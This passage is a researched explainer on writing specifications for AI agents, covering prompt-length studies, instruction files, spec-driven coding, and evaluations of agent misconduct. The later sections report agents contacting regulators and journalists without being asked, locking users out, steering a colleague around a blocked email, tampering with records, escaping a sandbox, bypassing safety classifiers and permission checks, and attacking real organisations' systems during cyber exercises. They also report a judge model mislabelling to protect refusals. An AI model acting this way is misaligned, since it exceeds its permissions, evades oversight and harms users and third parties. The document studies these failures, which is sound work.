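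Stating every requirement isn't a good solution either, because models follow each one less reliably when the prompt contains many. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt contained 19 of the 20 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them, missing about three per answer on average, and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%.

Conflicts explain part of the decline. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered the rate at which models met the other by more than five points. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the rest to models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once, because compliance with some requirements fell without any obvious conflict. For instance, GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points. But that requirement belongs to the code-explanation task, which also has the 500-word limit, so nineteen individually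 compatible requirements may still compete for space.

### Choosing what to state

Yang and colleagues' method for choosing treats each requirement as a switch. A prompt is then a list *r* of *n* zeros and ones, where 1 means that the prompt states the requirement, and the aim is to find

r* = argmax f(r), with r ∈ {0,1}ⁿ.

Here *f(r)* is the average rate at which the model meets the requirements, whether or not the prompt states them. Nineteen requirements allow more than half a million combinations, so the method tries only nine prompts. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next combination using a statistical model of the scores so far.

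Starting from 19-requirement prompts for Llama 3.3, the method raised the average by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. Most of the gain was in product descriptions, which rose from 83.5% to 92.2%, while travel advice barely changed. Rewording and reordering the prompt with feedback from the same validators gained 5.8 points but saved fewer tokens. Two general-purpose prompt optimisers, which lacked that feedback, gave no consistent improvement. The validators therefore seem to matter more than the search method.

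Because *f* is a plain average, the method gives an easily skimmed layout as much weight as a visa warning, which is a weakness when requirements differ in importance. A team could fix this by weighting each requirement by the harm that violating it would do. It should also keep the full list of requirements outside the prompt, since even a requirement that the model now meets without being told should be checked after the next update.

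### Newer models and a coding agent

The same researchers repeated the experiment on health advice and lesson planning, and also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model. The pattern held, although models met fewer of the unstated requirements (25.1%). Large drops in compliance after updates were again about twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones (4.3% against 2.3%). Models met 95.0% of requirements when given one, but 78.5% when given 19.

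They also gave a coding agent running a small Qwen model 25 rules for building websites, taken from an online community for the Cursor code editor. The agent's code met 44.1% of the rules on average. After the switch method had cut the prompt from 431 tokens to 121, it met 47.4%. The improvement is small, but the agent did no worse with a prompt nearly three quarters shorter.

### Instruction files in code repositories

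Stronger coding agents follow instructions better, but that doesn't necessarily make the instructions useful. Many code repositories contain an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, which a coding agent reads at the start of a session. The file typically describes the code, the tools to use and how to run the tests. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help agents complete real tasks.

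They built 138 tasks from past changes to 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had added such a file. Each agent attempted every task under three conditions: with no file, with a file that a model generated using the agent maker's recommended command, and with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests.

| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
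|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither the developers' files nor the generated ones made a significant difference compared with having no file, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an older benchmark built from popular repositories, generated files again made no significant difference.

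The files made the agents more expensive to run. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench and by 23% on the new tasks. With the developers' files, the cost rose from $1.15 to $1.30 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from $0.38 to $0.54 for GPT-5.2.

The extra cost arose largely because the agents followed the instructions in the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. But descriptions of the repository's layout didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner, probably because they could find that information themselves. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, generated files improved success by 2.7% on average. The researchers recommend including only instructions that an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the repository,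 such as unusual conventions.

A test suite measures only a small part of what these files are for. A team may want its agents to use uv, or to leave a certain directory alone, even if this never changes a test result. The study provides good evidence that we shouldn't expect general background to make an agent better at programming, but little evidence about whether a prohibition is worth writing.

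In the same paper, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite SWE-bench's task descriptions to be more precise. The model could see the finished code change but was told not to reveal it. With the new descriptions and no instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. Some hints may have leaked into the descriptions, although the researchers found none when they inspected their own 138 tasks. Even allowing for some leakage, details of the task seem to have helped far more than a description of the repository.

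*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no benefit to correctness with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Claude passed 25 of 45 runs with the full instruction file and 24 without it, while GPT-5.5 passed 29 of 51 with it and 30 without. With only 17 tasks, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time.

Khatri argues that the agents lacked programming skill rather than information. In one failed task, the agent retried a request after its login token expired, when it should have renewed the token beforehand. But a sentence in the task description could have specified this, so the failure may be partly due to a missing requirement.

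One line in a repository's instructions, a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, probably did save time. With it, Claude ran the whole suite 2.4 times per task on average instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner. These results come from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri did not plan in advance, but it is plausible that the warning helped, because without it an agent can learn how slow the suite is only by running it.

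### Agreeing a specification before coding

In specification-driven coding, people agree on a written specification before an agent generates any code. *How to write a good spec for AI agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a common four-stage version. An agent expands a short brief into a specification, writes a technical plan, divides it into small tasks and implements them, and a person checks the result of each stage. Osmani also recommends sorting limits into what the agent should always do, what it should ask about first and what it must never do.

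The main argument for careful specification is that it saves time and tokens. An essay published by O'Reilly points out that a vague request seems to save effort, but somebody then has to read the output, explain what was wrong and ask again, often several times. Drafting a specification has also become faster. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study at BMW in which a model drafted test scenarios in under five minutes, and practitioners often reported saving a full working day per feature. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that careful task specification can substantially reduce an agent's token use on some tasks.

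Claims about quality are harder to assess. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) cites controlled studies in which specifications refined by people reduced errors in generated code by "up to 50%", which is the largest reduction rather than the typical one. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), Claudino, Xing and colleagues scored the specifications in 114 open-source repositories. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the top-scoring third and 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, and larger teams differ in many other ways. Results for bug density were mixed.

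*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the idea in a controlled experiment. Agents had to rebuild 200 command-line programs, using each program's documentation and a copy they could run but not inspect. In the baseline, one agent explored the program and wrote code in any order. In the other condition, one agent only explored the program and wrote a specification, which a second agent then implemented. Across four models, including GPT-5.5, writing the specification first raised the share of tests passed by 6.9% to 21.3%.

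This is good evidence for investigating before coding, though some of the gain may come from the exploring agent's extra session of up to 1,000 turns. It is weaker evidence for agreeing a specification with people, because no people took part. The agent could also settle any question about how the copy should behave by checking the original program. The kitchenware shop has no finished refund agent to check, so its specification has to come from people who may not yet have decided what they want.

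Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed online discussions and public repositories for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They found that agents drafted most of the specifications, and that most people who used the tools read the specifications only partly or had another agent review them. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three. The tests will then pass defective code, which is a false acceptance.

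Most interviewees found that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team reported that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long, and it couldn't show that the code was better. Practitioners mostly skipped specifications for small changes, which is sensible if correcting the result takes less effort than writing the document.

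Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a specification may come from writing it, because writing makes people decide what they want before they delegate. They propose comparing three conditions: the user writes a specification and the agent receives it, the user writes one but the agent never sees it, and the user writes none. If the agent did equally well in the first two, a few minutes' thought and a better request might be enough.

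### Intent debt

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) uses *intent debt* to mean a lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI systems need to work on software safely. Technical debt is a problem in the code, and cognitive debt is a team's loss of shared understanding. A requirement gap can exist on a project's first day, whereas intent debt accumulates as people make decisions without recording why. Intent debt makes requirement gaps harder to close later because the people who knew the reasons forget them or leave.

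Osmani's *The Intent Debt* (2026) gives the example of a program that waits 300 milliseconds before responding to a user's input. Somebody may have chosen that delay after careful testing, or typed the number once and never thought about it again. An agent can read the code and suggest a plausible reason, but it may be wrong. Since an agent starts most sessions afresh, it may have to guess again each time.

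Recording reasons also helps when the specification and the code disagree. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that ends a user's session after 30 minutes and code that ends it after 60. Either the agent departed from the specification, or someone changed the limit deliberately and forgot to update the specification. A check can find the mismatch but can't determine which number is right. If the specification had read "30 minutes, because our auditor requires it", the team would know to ask the auditor whether the 30-minute limit still applies.

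Osmani recommends recording important decisions when people make them, and using AGENTS.md to state what the team intends rather than to hold a generated description of the code. Gloaguen and colleagues' results support the second recommendation. But if the reason for every decision goes into a file that the agent reads each session, the file will soon be long and partly out of date. A separate decision log, which the agent can search before making a change, would preserve the reasons without adding to every prompt.

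### Asking instead of writing

Some gaps are easier to close by asking the user than by adding a rule. If a customer has two open orders and writes "please cancel my order", no general rule can identify the right order, but the customer can. The agent should ask when the request and everything else it can see allow more than one sequence of actions and the difference matters to the user. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes an agent whose user asked it to "handle" a payment request. The agent paid, although the user might equally have wanted to reject the request or just hear about it.

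Asking a question is worthwhile when *p* × *C* exceeds the loss from asking, where *p* is the probability that the agent's preferred interpretation is wrong and *C* is the loss from a wrong action. For example, if there is a 10% chance of cancelling the wrong order and putting it right would take two hours of staff time, the expected loss is 12 minutes, so a one-minute question is worth asking. If the mistake would take thirty seconds to undo, the agent should act without asking.

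An agent has to notice the second interpretation before it can ask about it. Claudino and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents had difficulty recognising missing information, even when asking would have improved their solutions. Similarly, in the experiment by Ji and colleagues, one model asked in fewer than half of its runs and another almost never did. There is little evidence on the strongest current models, so it would be unwise to assume that they reliably ask.

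A separate check can catch some of what the agent misses. She and colleagues built one that examines each proposed tool call before it runs. It checks whether the tool is relevant to the request, whether every argument can be traced to the request or earlier results, and whether the context supports only one interpretation. If the call fails any of these tests, the software can block it and ask the user.

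Across 11 models, the three-part check made errors on 2.1% of the misaligned runs in one benchmark, compared with 44.3% when a language model only judged whether each action matched the user's intent. On a second benchmark, the three-part check reduced the error rate from 32.4% to 18.7%. It still intervened in 13.0% of the runs that completed their task on that benchmark, down from 31.2%. These figures include wrong tools and wrong arguments as well as ambiguous requests, so they don't measure how well the check notices ambiguity alone. They suggest that asking a model specific questions about a tool call works better than asking whether the call looks right.

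Written instructions can make an agent more likely to ask questions by stating when it should ask. "If the customer has more than one open order, ask which one before cancelling" gives the agent a fact to look up, whereas "Ask if anything is unclear" relies on it to notice that something is unclear. Software could also enforce the rule about open orders by requiring the customer to confirm an order number. Osmani recommends a read-only planning mode in which the agent questions the user before it can change anything, which also avoids interruptions later. If the agent keeps asking the same question and always gets the same answer, that answer should go in the specification.

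### Which requirements deserve a line

A requirement is worth writing down if the agent won't reliably meet it otherwise, can't look it up, and would cause enough trouble by getting it wrong. The kitchenware shop can test the first condition by running the agent without the instruction on tickets where the requirement applies, using a refund tool that only records requests. By Yang and colleagues' formula, 29 runs without a violation would rule out a violation rate above about 10%, with 95% confidence. That may be enough for requirements about tone or layout, but it is far too weak where a violation could lead to an injury or a lawsuit. The shop should keep those instructions even if the agent passes the test without them.

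The results in the middle column below are invented, but the shop could obtain them in an afternoon or two.

| Requirement | What the shop finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in the customer's language | The agent does so in every trial | Leaves it out of the prompt and keeps a test |
| Explain what an order status means | The order tool already returns an explanation | Leaves it out |
| Accept damage claims up to 45 days after delivery | The agent guesses 30 days | Writes the number down, with the reason |
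| Hand over any ticket that mentions an injury | Such tickets are rare, and one mistake could be expensive | Writes it down and adds enforcement in software |
| Cancel the order the customer means | The answer differs from ticket to ticket | Writes a rule to ask when there are several |
| Accept holiday returns until 31 January | The agent doesn't know about the extension | Writes it down and deletes it on 1 February |

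The shop should repeat the trials whenever it changes its model, because the agent may stop doing things it used to do without being told. The trials can also show which existing lines to remove. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the testing instructions from generated files for GPT-5.2, the cost per task on their own benchmark fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success. The O'Reilly essay recommends deleting text that restates finished code and keeping business reasons, safety limits and the things a system is not meant to do, since code expresses these poorly.

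## One instruction, different tools: tests of agents that report wrongdoing

Each requirement in the kitchenware shop's table specifies an action for the agent. Many prompts also describe an attitude, with phrases such as "take initiative" or "do the right thing", perhaps because a developer wants the agent to ask fewer questions. These phrases don't specify an action, so their effect depends heavily on which tools the agent has.

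The best-known example is in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model frequently took drastic action when it found evidence of egregious wrongdoing by its users, had access to a command line, and had a system prompt containing a phrase like "take initiative", "act boldly" or "consider your impact". In these cases, it locked users out of systems it could reach or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

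In the transcript Anthropic published, Claude worked as an information-management assistant at a simulated pharmaceutical company. The system prompt told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedures. A simulated user asked a simple, loosely related question. Claude read the files and found a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It emailed the FDA and a government inspector general, copying the securities regulator and the news organisation ProPublica. Nobody had asked for a report, and Claude did all this in a single turn, before the user could intervene.

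Anthropic described this prompt as moderately leading and saw similar, somewhat less extreme actions with subtler prompts. The company says that in ordinary coding, the same readiness to take initiative mostly makes the model more actively helpful. It can also make the model do too much, such as cleaning up a whole piece of code when the user asked for one specific change.

A classifier searched 414 test conversations for surprising high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 for Opus 4, 45 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic designed many of these conversations to provoke bad behaviour, so the counts can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often such actions happen in normal use.

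Anthropic advised caution with instructions that invite initiative "in contexts that could appear ethically questionable". This applies even to innocent companies, because their files can still look alarming. A law firm's case documents, for example, may be full of evidence of other people's fraud.

### Changing the wording and the tools

Before the end of that month, the developer Theo Browne had built SnitchBench to test whether other models do the same. In the test, described in Willison's *How often do LLMs snitch?* (2025), each model acts as an internal auditing tool, able to write logs and send emails, at a fictional drug company whose executives are concealing deaths in a trial. With the "act boldly" wording from Anthropic's transcript, models contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2 Flash and Grok 3 mini contacted the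 government every time, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs. According to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*, the later Grok 4 contacted the government in 100% of runs and the media in 90%.

So the behaviour was not unique to Claude, but models given the same words and tools sent their reports to different recipients. When Willison ran a version of the test on o4-mini, it wrote to the company's own compliance officer and general counsel.

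SnitchBench also has a tamer prompt, without the appeal to conscience, and a variant that replaces the email tool with a command line. *What can be learned from scary demos?*, a write-up of a hackathon project, reports that many models contacted outsiders when they had an email tool, but only Claude Opus 4 did when it had a command line with internet access instead. Even the tamer prompt said of the tools, "You decide when to use them and how to use them". Deleting that sentence stopped the reporting. Keeping the sentence but merging the logging tool into the command line also stopped it.

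This small experiment ran the models without reasoning and stopped each conversation after at most four turns, so it may have missed up to half of the reports. It started from the documents that had produced the most reporting, which makes the disappearance of reporting more striking. The write-up concludes that the behaviour needs a very unlikely combination of circumstances. It also notes that the models, when asked, recognised all the prompts as tests.

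Anthropic later varied several factors using Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the users and simulates the tools for another. Seven models did routine office tasks in fictional organisations, with evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. A judge model then scored how strongly each showed whistleblowing behaviour. In the original scenarios, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged about 0.8 and GPT-5 about 0.25. When the prompt no longer gave the models freedom to act independently, every model's score fell to its lowest level or close to it, and GPT-5's fell below 0.05. Scores also fell when the organisation's leaders were not complicit or the wrongdoing was harmless, but by smaller and more varied amounts.

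In the harmless cases, some models tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy or pouring clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that these models may have been following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. Scenarios other than pharmaceutical fraud can also trigger reporting. *Why do Generative AI Models Snitch?* (2025), a university research project, found whistleblowing and data leaks in a benchmark of 100 adversarial scenarios from 25 domains.

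*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (November 2025) used a more varied and realistic set of staged scenarios to study how often agents disclosed suspected misconduct to outside parties, such as regulators, without the user's instruction or knowledge. Rates varied widely between model families. They rose substantially when the system prompt included a nudge to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. The models showed fewer signs of recognising a test than in comparable earlier work, which partly answers the objection that SnitchBench is too artificial.

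| Wording | Tools | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| "Act boldly", follow your conscience | Log writer and email | Contacted the government in 77.8% of SnitchBench runs |
| "Take initiative" or similar | Command line | Claude Opus 4 frequently locked users out or sent mass emails |
| "You decide when to use them" | Log writer and email | Many models contacted outsiders |
| "You decide when to use them" | Log writer and separate command line | Only Claude Opus 4 contacted outsiders |
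| "You decide when to use them" | One command line that also writes logs | Reporting disappeared |
| That sentence deleted | Log writer and separate command line | Reporting disappeared |
| A nudge to act morally | Staged workplace scenarios | Reporting rose substantially |
| A detailed workflow | Additional tools | Reporting fell |

The rows come from different tests, so only the direction of each change is worth comparing. The result depends on both the wording and the tools, as it did with the customer database.

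### Why extra tools can lower the rate

More tools lead to less reporting, probably because they give the agent other ways to respond. If an agent has just read about concealed deaths and has little besides an email client, the obvious next step is to email someone outside the organisation. If it can also flag a document for review or open a ticket with the compliance team, it can act on its concern internally. A workflow helps further by specifying the next step.

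The hackathon write-up offers a related explanation for why merging tools had the same effect. Damning documents alongside a separate communication tool resemble the start of a story in which somebody exposes the company, and a model trained on fiction and news may continue that story. In both explanations, the model's behaviour depends on which actions the tools make obvious, and the number of tools doesn't reliably show which those are.

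Alternatively, extra tools and steps may lower reporting simply by keeping the agent busy. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving one group of agents an irrelevant tool, such as a calendar, and another group a way to contact compliance. If the calendar lowered reporting just as much, distraction would be the better explanation.

### When software blocks the outside route

Newer models rarely leak on their own, even in scenarios designed to tempt them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in a simulated AI company, mostly as an assistant called Atlas. Atlas discovers that the company is about to overstate how well its new model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Agents sent confidential information outside the company without authorisation nine times in 260 runs, with 20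 runs for each model. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, six other models did so once each, and the other six never did.

That count excludes cases where a person sends the information with the agent's help. In one run, the system prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". As Atlas, it raised the problem with increasingly senior managers until the company's leadership reviewed the evidence and told it to drop the matter. Atlas accepted the decision. Then the new model launched, the head of evaluations resigned and the folder of evidence disappeared.

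Atlas tried to email an outside audit team, but the mail system blocked the message. It could read a channel shared with other AI companies but couldn't post there. It then considered which of its colleagues might be willing to act, picked a frightened junior researcher called Jenny, and sent her a link to the evidence. When she asked for help, it drafted a harmless-looking question, which she posted in the channel. Atlas had also warned her about the risk to her job and told her she didn't have to do anything. The researchers had instructed the model playing the colleagues never to suggest going outside the company.

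The enforced limit kept Atlas's email inside the company, but Atlas could still talk to someone with wider permissions than its own. An agent's practical reach includes what it can persuade people to do, which a list of its credentials won't show. Claude Opus 4.7 handled a similar situation better. It refused to give Jenny its observations because that would have meant using her to continue something it had agreed to drop.

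In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a startup founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. Its behaviour varied between runs. In some it helped him, and in 13 of 20 it tampered with company records. In others it refused. In at least one it passed details to the lawyer handling the company's closure and then, after the founder told it to stop acting, warned investors not to rely on his figures.

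### A phrase about attitude grants discretion

An agent told to "take initiative" chooses its own actions from those its tools allow. The same instruction therefore permits different actions for agents with different tools, and adding a tool expands what it permits even if nobody edits the prompt.

Suppose the kitchenware shop adds "Take initiative when a customer may be at risk" to its prompt. If a customer reports an exploding pressure cooker, an agent that can only look up orders can do no more than warn that customer. With access to the product catalogue, it could withdraw the cooker from sale. With an unrestricted email tool, it could write to everyone who bought one, or to the product-safety regulator, based on one unverified message. The shop may want some of these responses, but the instruction doesn't specify which.

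An author can check such a phrase by asking what a model convinced of an emergency might do with each of the agent's tools. If any of those actions would be unacceptable, the author needs to replace the phrase with the behaviour they had in mind. The shop's stop rule already has the agent hand over any ticket that mentions an injury, which gives it an obvious way to act on its concern. The shop need only add "Contact no other customers and nobody outside the company." It can also enforce part of that instruction by making the email tool reject outside addresses. If the shop only wanted the agent to ask fewer questions, it could name the decisions the agent can make without asking, as its $50 refund rule does.

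The check has to cover tools that don't look like communication tools. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that Claude models sent police a false tip and filed visa forms during tests. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. An agent with a web browser can still reach any authority that accepts reports through an online form, so removing its email tool doesn't remove its ability to contact the police.

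An agent also has discretion when its instructions don't mention boundaries. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a test in which Fable 5.1 could send code to a compiler outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In one of thousands of trials, it used the compiler to fetch files it shouldn't have been able to read. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity, and comments that models without proper instructions about a task's boundaries will use all their tools "in expansive and sometimes surprising ways".

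The same system card reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, which is a reason to state boundaries explicitly. But in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with permission checks disabled, and it sometimes overstated what the user had authorised.

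### Is reporting a defect?

Willison argues that the models in SnitchBench did what the prompt told them to do. On that view, the specification is at fault. A company that writes "act boldly" to make its assistant less hesitant has a requirement gap, because the instruction permits behaviour the company would never accept.

The case of the founder's laptop is harder because the user wants fraud. Lynch and colleagues point to model developers' published rules. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing as an example. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, directs the model to raise concerns or decline to continue. But Lynch and colleagues find the constitution ambiguous in the Atlas case, because it also counts hiding a product's risks from the public as an illegitimate use of power.

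*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues for letting AI systems report wrongdoing. An agent that reads a company's files and messages may see evidence that few employees see. Developers regard today's reporting as an unwanted side effect and haven't trained models to do it well, for instance by matching each report to the strength of its evidence. The essay argues that such training is likely to work and that the closest alternatives, including relying on human whistleblowers, also have shortcomings.

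Anthropic agrees that AI reporting could in principle prevent large-scale harm, but considers it generally inappropriate for current systems, which often see only part of a situation and misunderstand what they do see. A calculation shows why even rare misunderstandings matter. If *p* is the share of cases with real misconduct, *s* the share of those that the agent reports, and *f* the share of innocent cases that it reports by mistake, the proportion of its reports that are correct is

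ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

In a hypothetical example, one company in a thousand is committing serious fraud, and an agent reports 90% of the guilty companies and 1% of the innocent ones. Only about 8% of its reports would be correct. For half to be correct, it could report no more than about one innocent company in 1,100. Agents that report clean water as wrongdoing are unlikely to be that accurate.

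The calculation is a stronger argument against contacting regulators than against telling a compliance officer, who can often dismiss a mistaken report in minutes without harming anyone outside the company. But the compliance officer may be part of the fraud. In the Atlas scenario, Atlas's concern was legitimate and somebody inside the company was probably covering up a safety problem, though the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) saw the case as raising questions about whether humans can rein in AI. If all outside reporting is forbidden, an agent will sometimes stay silent about real wrongdoing. Forbidding it still seems the better choice for now, provided the agent can refuse to take part and has a person to tell.

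### What a gate would have seen

A gate that checks only the agent's final answer would have missed the pharmaceutical emails, because the agent sent them before it finished its turn. The answer could have been an accurate summary of the documents.

A gate on each tool call could easily have checked emails by comparing the recipients with a list of approved addresses. Command lines are harder to check because the agent can submit a report through a web form or a script. SnitchBench's scoring instructions cover emails to government addresses and commands that send data to government websites, and a gate could look for similar signs. It could then hold the message for a person to review, without deciding whether the accusation is true.

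Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated judge for the way Atlas guided Jenny, because each step looked reasonable on its own. To spot the problem, a reviewer would have needed the whole conversation and the earlier instruction to drop the matter.

A language model used as the gate may also be biased in the agent's favour. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked only whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. When told that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. Its error rate fell to 3.3% when "compliant" was the label that would count against the refusals. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about.

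A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut the Claude models' error rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%, though several of them then often declined to give a label. Anyone using a model to approve or block actions should therefore let it decline, and should hold the action for a person to review when it does. Under the original definition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls even when it could decline.

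## A prompt that wrongly said there was no internet: Anthropic's cyber evaluations

A specification can be false as well as vague. During security exercises in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations in four incidents, after prompts had told them they had no internet access. Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and added the fourth on 9 September, with a much longer analysis, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

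All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". Anthropic runs these exercises before releasing a model to find out what it can do. Each prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, knew this. The prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope or limit where the model could look for the flag.

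The specification therefore had two faults. The prompt's sentence about the internet was a model gap, because it described an environment that didn't exist. The missing scope was a requirement gap. Anthropic and Irregular certainly wanted the models to leave outside organisations alone, but they probably saw no need for a rule saying so while everyone thought the network was closed.

### What happened in the four incidents

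| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | A third party's machine, where it read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag on its assigned target | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, where it downloaded user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
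| Claude Mythos 5 | Its chosen route to the flag ran through PyPI, a public registry of Python software | 15 outside systems that installed a malicious package it had published, and a security vendor's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | An unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

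Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, making seven runs in all. Each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no person taking part.

Anthropic didn't notice the incidents at the time, and neither did the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for anything similar. The search missed some transcripts, and the incident from January came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

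### The explanation in July

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. The prompts had asked the models to attack something and had said there was no internet access, so the models assumed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Anthropic thought the models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompts had clearly explained what was in scope. It was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped of its own accord once it recognised a real target.

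Some of the evidence in the July report already did not fit this explanation well. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then argued itself out of the concern. One of its arguments was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct but which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

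### Why Anthropic changed its mind

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. It identified *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

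To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, the researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly labelled only three results that way, or about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

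This comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos 5, because the copies hadn't seen the prompt. A reader who has good reason to think there is no internet should demand more evidence than one who hasn't. If *L* is how many times likelier each observation is on the real internet than in a simulation, then after *n* independent observations

odds of real internet = initial odds × Lⁿ.

If the prompt makes a simulation a thousand times likelier than the real internet, ten observations with *L* = 2 would bring the odds to about even, and twenty would make the real internet a thousand times likelier. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, so by this estimate the prompt can excuse its early confusion but not how long the confusion lasted. But a good simulation imitates real systems, so each observation may be weaker evidence than *L* = 2 implies, and the observations aren't independent.

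The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero, even though the evidence for a real internet had grown. When asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

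In the most telling experiment, the researchers edited one tool result to make it clearer that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the edit. If a false belief had caused these actions, as the July explanation assumed, weakening that belief should have made them less frequent.

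The internal research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first seemed. When the researchers replayed its run from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped, and about 530 to reach 95%. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

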